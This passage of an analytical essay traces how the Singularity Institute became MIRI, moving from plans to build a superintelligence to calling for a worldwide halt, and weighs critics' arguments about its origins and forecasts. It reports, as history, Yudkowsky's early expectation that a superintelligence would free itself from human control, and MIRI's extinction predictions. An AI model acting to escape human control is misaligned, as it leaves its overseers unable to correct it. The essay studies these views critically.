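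Yudkowsky still expected to build an AI himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he challenged readers to name anyone else who both intended to build an AGI and admitted to not yet knowing how. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented that Yudkowsky seemed to want a very robust solution to Friendly AI first and a powerful AGI second. Legg thought this was risky because, without a concrete design to work on, Yudkowsky would probably miss important problems, and somebody else would probably build a powerful AGI before he finished. Another reader replied that there was no point in building an AGI sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good. Legg's objection is strong if the plan is to be first, but much weaker if the plan is to give other builders a theory they can use.

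By August 2011 the institute seemed to have chosen to work on theory. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", and its research strategy as solving open problems in Friendly AI theory. With another $500,000 a year, the institute would do things such as hire two researchers, offer prizes and run a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians. The plan listed no project to build an AI. It said Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and "return to Friendly AI research", so he had set that research aside for a time.

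The institute seems never to have announced that it no longer expected to build a superhuman AI. The change most likely came in 2010 or 2011, when it had dropped OpenCog, rewritten its stated purpose around theory and drawn up a plan with no AI project in it. But the plan covered only the next year or two, and might have left out an AI project just because Yudkowsky thought he could not safely begin one. Building AI had been the institute's main purpose. By 2013 it was a last resort, and the final clause of that year's longer statement of purpose still allowed the organisation to build a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

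### The sale of the Summit and the new name

The institute had run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other emerging technologies, since 2006. Reinhart (2011), an outsider who studied the institute's tax returns in *SIAI*, found that the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute treated the Summit as a source of money and recruits and suggested taking it abroad, perhaps to Australia. But in December 2012 the institute sold it to Singularity University, a separate Silicon Valley organisation that taught courses on new technologies. Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale, said the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute.

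The organisation announced its new name on 30 January 2013. It said that it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with Singularity University, and that the new name fitted its work better. In April Luke Muehlhauser said that MIRI would do less public outreach and focus its research on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI's activities changed in 2013, but its aim hardly did. The mission in the 2011 plan and the new purpose on the 2013 tax return are worded almost identically. The organisation had stopped treating the creation of a singularity as its job before it removed "Singularity" from its name.

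### Calling for a halt

Opposition to other people's AI projects came much later. In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky still thought warnings about the harm of government regulation were "more or less correct", and he doubted that governments would do anything sensible about Friendly AI. He had become equally doubtful about scientists and private companies, but he was not asking anyone to ban their work.

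According to MIRI, its leaders began to worry in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they had become pessimistic that alignment research would succeed in time. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky publicly called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on training large new AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. In May 2024 MIRI adopted an official strategy of persuading the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced systems. The team working on the mathematical foundations of alignment left MIRI the next month.

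MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a long statement of its position, predicts human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Yudkowsky had reached the central idea, that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals, by the end of 2002. He and his colleagues later changed their minds about what could be done about it. In 2002 he hoped to work out how to give a superintelligence good goals before building one himself, but by 2024 MIRI expected companies to build one with that problem unsolved.

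In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "anyone" in the title includes careful people with good intentions, which the institute's founders had believed they were. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had advised supporters to evade regulation, but in 2025 MIRI drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It also announced a research agenda for an "Off Switch", a way to halt AI development, though the founders had planned no off switch for their own AI.

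The accounts show the same shift. MIRI's *Financial Statements*, which auditors approved in July 2026, show outreach spending rising from $1.8 million in 2024 to $3.8 million in 2025, while research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. The notes still describe research on "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior" as the way the organisation pursues its objective, so official descriptions of this kind can evidently lag well behind what an organisation does.

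The tax returns have the same weakness. The purpose stated in 2013 appears again on the 2014 return in the charity database Civic Intelligence, and on the 2022 return in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, still lists among its charitable purposes, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". MIRI's chief financial officer signed it on 7 November 2025, less than two months after the book came out. The wording is weak evidence of MIRI's aims in 2025, because it seems to have been copied from earlier returns. The same passage still offers advice to "researchers, leasers and laypeople", in which "leasers" is presumably a 2013 error for "leaders". The clause also doesn't strictly contradict the call for a halt, because MIRI wants the halt to last only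 until someone has solved the alignment problem.

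## Judging what critics draw from the origin

Most people who use the founding story against MIRI know that it later changed its mind. They argue that the change was shallower than it looks, or that the institute had already done its damage. Some of these arguments depend on details of the story that the critics do not always get right.

### How critics tell the story

The most influential version of this criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they traced the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. The first four are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism (the hope of settling and re-engineering the universe). The others are Rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to study better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence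 to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great moral weight to the distant future). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

A summary of the paper by Globaia lists the Singularity Institute under singularitarianism. This is accurate, since Yudkowsky ran a mailing list for Singularitarians and said in 2001 that the institute's purpose was to implement the singularity directly.

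In *TESCREAL*, a later book chapter, Torres attributed to the whole movement the belief that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it. Yudkowsky's writing from 1999 and 2000 shows the same haste but not the aim of control. He told Samantha Atkins that the superintelligence would make itself independent of human control, and in *Creating Friendly AI* he advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. The founders hoped the machine would be good, which is arguably a more alarming plan than hoping to control it.

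Torres has also given two different accounts of when the worry began. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, they wrote that some people began to fear the plan would backfire "as the AGI finish line got closer", and quoted Yudkowsky as the example. This is wrong about Yudkowsky, who decided in 2002 that his own design would have killed everyone. An argument about goals changed his mind, not progress in AI. Torres's description better fits MIRI's later opposition to AI development, which the prospect of superhuman AI arriving soon helped prompt. In a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave a better date, saying that Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s.

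The science writer Adam Becker begins *More Everything Forever* (2025) with Yudkowsky. In a review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) reported that Becker finds an "ideology of technological salvation" among AI's enthusiasts, who think that once the AI is aligned, technology will take care of everything else. The phrase suits *The Plan to Singularity*, in which a superhuman AI was supposed to save humanity from nanotechnological war. Farrell's own outline of Yudkowsky's career begins with the search for ways to constrain AI, about which Yudkowsky was first optimistic and then pessimistic. It omits the years when Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would need no constraint, so even this critical review gives a more favorable account of MIRI here than the evidence supports.

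Watkins (2025), in the *New Statesman* article *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, gets the institute's goal right but its history out of order. He says Yudkowsky started the website Less Wrong before writing *Coding a Transhuman AI* and founding the institute, but Less Wrong came later, in 2009. The mistake makes the institute look like the product of an established movement with a doctrine and followers, when it began as three people, two of whom had met on a mailing list. Watkins also describes Yudkowsky's programming language as the starting point for the AI, although Yudkowsky had written that the seed AI did not depend on it.

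Watkins was also wrong to write that Yudkowsky now rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem "is possible to solve in principle". Torres quoted that line to disagree with it in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of the book published in Truthdig.

The software engineer Ian Duncan is more interested in whether the public should trust these people. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his equity vested. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Duncan replied that the loudest warnings come from one "twenty-five-year-old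 internet subculture", and that nobody can judge them without knowing its history. That age is about right if the subculture began with *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, though the Extropians were discussing the same subjects in the 1990s.

### Whether a shared origin means shared faults

Torres argues that the people racing to build AGI and the people warning against it belong to one movement. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres said both camps imagine the same future of digital, immortal, space-faring minds and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres trace that vision to twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, anyone who rejects the vision has a reason to distrust both camps.

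The shared ancestry is real. Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI, was the institute's director of research, and Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on his blog posts two years before co-founding DeepMind. *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the remark that the effective altruism, rationality and AI safety communities "share so much history".

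Brennan accepted much of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. That similarity is real, but it wouldn't tell the peasant which party was right about taxes.

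Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some premises as though they held a single set of beliefs. An effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Brennan also argued that the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years, and has little to do with philosophy. That goes too far, because two people who agree that the risk is one in a thousand can still disagree about how much to give up now to reduce it, which depends partly on how much they value people who do not exist yet.

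Someone who dislikes the movements MIRI came from still has to decide whether its central prediction is true. Torres, a former longtermist who now rejects nearly everything that movement values, still accepts the prediction. In the Truthdig review, they agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, though Torres doubted that one was anywhere close. I. J. Good also gave his warning decades before there were any Extropians.

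A better version of the argument is about a habit of reasoning. In 2000 Brian Atkins answered Eugene Leitl's fears by saying that other people were working on AI too. According to Farrell, OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit because they did not trust commercial interests to get AGI right, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which was supposed to take the risk more seriously. Each group thought that somebody would build AI anyway and that their own group would be more careful than the others. This looks like an inherited fault, and the institute had it early. But Yudkowsky gave up this reasoning in 2002, so it counts against the companies more than against MIRI.

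### What MIRI still wants

Torres's main charge in the review is that MIRI has not really changed. Torres wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "want to build ASI [artificial superintelligence] as quickly as possible" and merely think humanity is not ready. On this reading, the book's title should have referred to anyone building ASI in the near future.

Torres has good evidence that MIRI still hopes for a superhuman AI, but not that it wants one as quickly as possible. In a footnote that Torres quoted from a 2024 report, MIRI wrote that failing ever to build smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". The old clause on MIRI's tax return, about implementing such an intelligence "as necessary", is further evidence of this hope, which has survived every change of strategy since 2000. But MIRI asks for a worldwide halt of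 indefinite length, so it is not in a hurry, except in the weak sense that anyone would like a good thing sooner. Yudkowsky did want to hurry in 2000, when he was counting the deaths caused by each day of delay.

Torres also alleged that the authors hid their views. Many readers will take the book's line "Humanity could still decide not to build it" to mean never building it. The complaint is fair for a book written for the general public, but MIRI published the view in a report, which makes it harder to call a secret.

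The more serious objection is about what would follow a safe superintelligence. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman successors. Torres thinks Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing the final kind. Some of Yudkowsky's statements support this. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he did not mind being replaced by a better organism but was worried that "the organism won't be better". In another exchange, he said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though he added that nobody faces this choice.

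These remarks show that Yudkowsky would put worthwhile successors above the survival of the species if he had to choose, but not that he is indifferent to the species. In a passage Torres also quoted, he saw the case for letting living people keep their youth and refuse any upgrade to their brains. Yudkowsky said all the most alarming lines in conversation, so they are weaker evidence about Soares or MIRI's policy.

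For now, Torres and MIRI want nearly the same policy. Torres wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence because they think nobody could ever control it, and they cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a lasting guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine. If Yampolskiy is right, MIRI's condition for ending its halt will never be met, and the halt should last as long as Torres's ban. The difference between a conditional halt and a permanent ban would matter if somebody wrongly announced that they had solved alignment. Under MIRI's proposed international agreement, the builders would no longer decide whether to go ahead, but somebody would still have to judge whether a solution was real.

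### How much the old errors should count

Torres began the review with a list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions. In 1996 he expected the singularity in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. He thought nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. In the early 2000s he said his team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky's dates varied from one message to another, so the forecasts were less settled than Torres makes them sound, but he expected far too much too soon whichever dates one uses.

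Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made a more careful case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought effective altruists were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very pessimistic estimates simply because they were Yudkowsky's. His examples included the nanotechnology forecast and the belief that a small team could build an AGI by about 2010. He also cited Yudkowsky's later confidence that AI would advance in a sudden leap, within one project and without enormous computing power. This last example matters because Yudkowsky was still defending that view in 2008, when he could no longer blame his youth or his mistake about morality.

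Others replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the worst of these predictions, and that he has publicly disowned the thinking behind them. The admission counts in his favour, because he found the flaw in his 1997 argument himself, when he had an institute and a donor depending on the project, and in 2008 he described it more harshly than most of his critics do. This is good evidence that he can change his mind, but only his later forecasts could show whether his forecasting became reliable.

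A list of failures cannot measure that either, because it leaves out the successes. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with being one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously. A fair score would have to include that, and separate his early mistakes about dates from his early mistake about outcomes. He expected superhuman AI too soon, which is a reason to discount his short timelines. But he also expected it to turn out well, and that error hardly shows that he is too gloomy now. The errors all involved great confidence in a chain of abstract reasoning. His present case also relies on abstract reasoning, so this part of the record should worry his admirers most.

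One section of Duncan's follow-up essay, *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), is headed "A reference check is not an ad hominem". He is right when people are asked to take somebody's word, so Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to give less weight to his stated odds of extinction. It has much less bearing on his argument that intelligence does not by itself produce good goals, because readers can examine that argument without trusting him.

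Other people now warn about AI too. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. If researchers like Hubinger had reached their views independently, Yudkowsky's old forecasts would hardly matter. Duncan objects that they come from the same subculture, and he has a point, since people who learned an argument from one another do not provide independent support for it. But researchers inside the companies also work with systems that did not exist in 2000, so they have some evidence that the subculture could not have given them.

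### Whether the institute sped AI up anyway

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post.

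Watkins and Farrell both report that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel prize, but Altman wrote only that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the peace prize for accelerating AGI. The compliment was partly a jab, because Yudkowsky had been criticising OpenAI and regards that acceleration as a disaster.

Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a first-hand witness to why it started. He was repeating what others had told him about DeepMind, but other accounts mostly support it. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel and secured his backing for DeepMind at the Singularity Summit, Yudkowsky's annual conference, which Thiel funded.

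Business Insider, relaying *The New York Times*, reported that Hassabis met Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had prepared for a year and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel met with Hassabis and his co-founders, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The two accounts are compatible if Thiel gave the party for people at the Summit, which seems likely. The institute's conference probably did bring Hassabis and Thiel together. Yudkowsky's personal part is less clear, and The Spectator says only that he played a role in the introduction.

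It is much harder to say how far this sped AI up. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and would probably have found another way to do it, in which case the institute saved DeepMind some months. But few investors would fund AGI research in 2010, so without the Summit the company might have started much later or not at all. Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more to accelerate AGI "than anyone else" cannot be checked, and it leaves out the engineers who made the systems work.

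None of this depends on why the institute was founded. Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, when the institute was turning from building AI to theory. An organisation set up purely to warn people could have held the same conference and introduced the same guests. It could also have helped bring about OpenAI, whose founders wanted to build AGI partly because they feared what would happen if somebody else did. The institute's own attempts to build AI came to very little. Critics who want to hold MIRI partly responsible for the present race have a better case if they point to what it did around 2010 rather than to what its founders intended in 2000.
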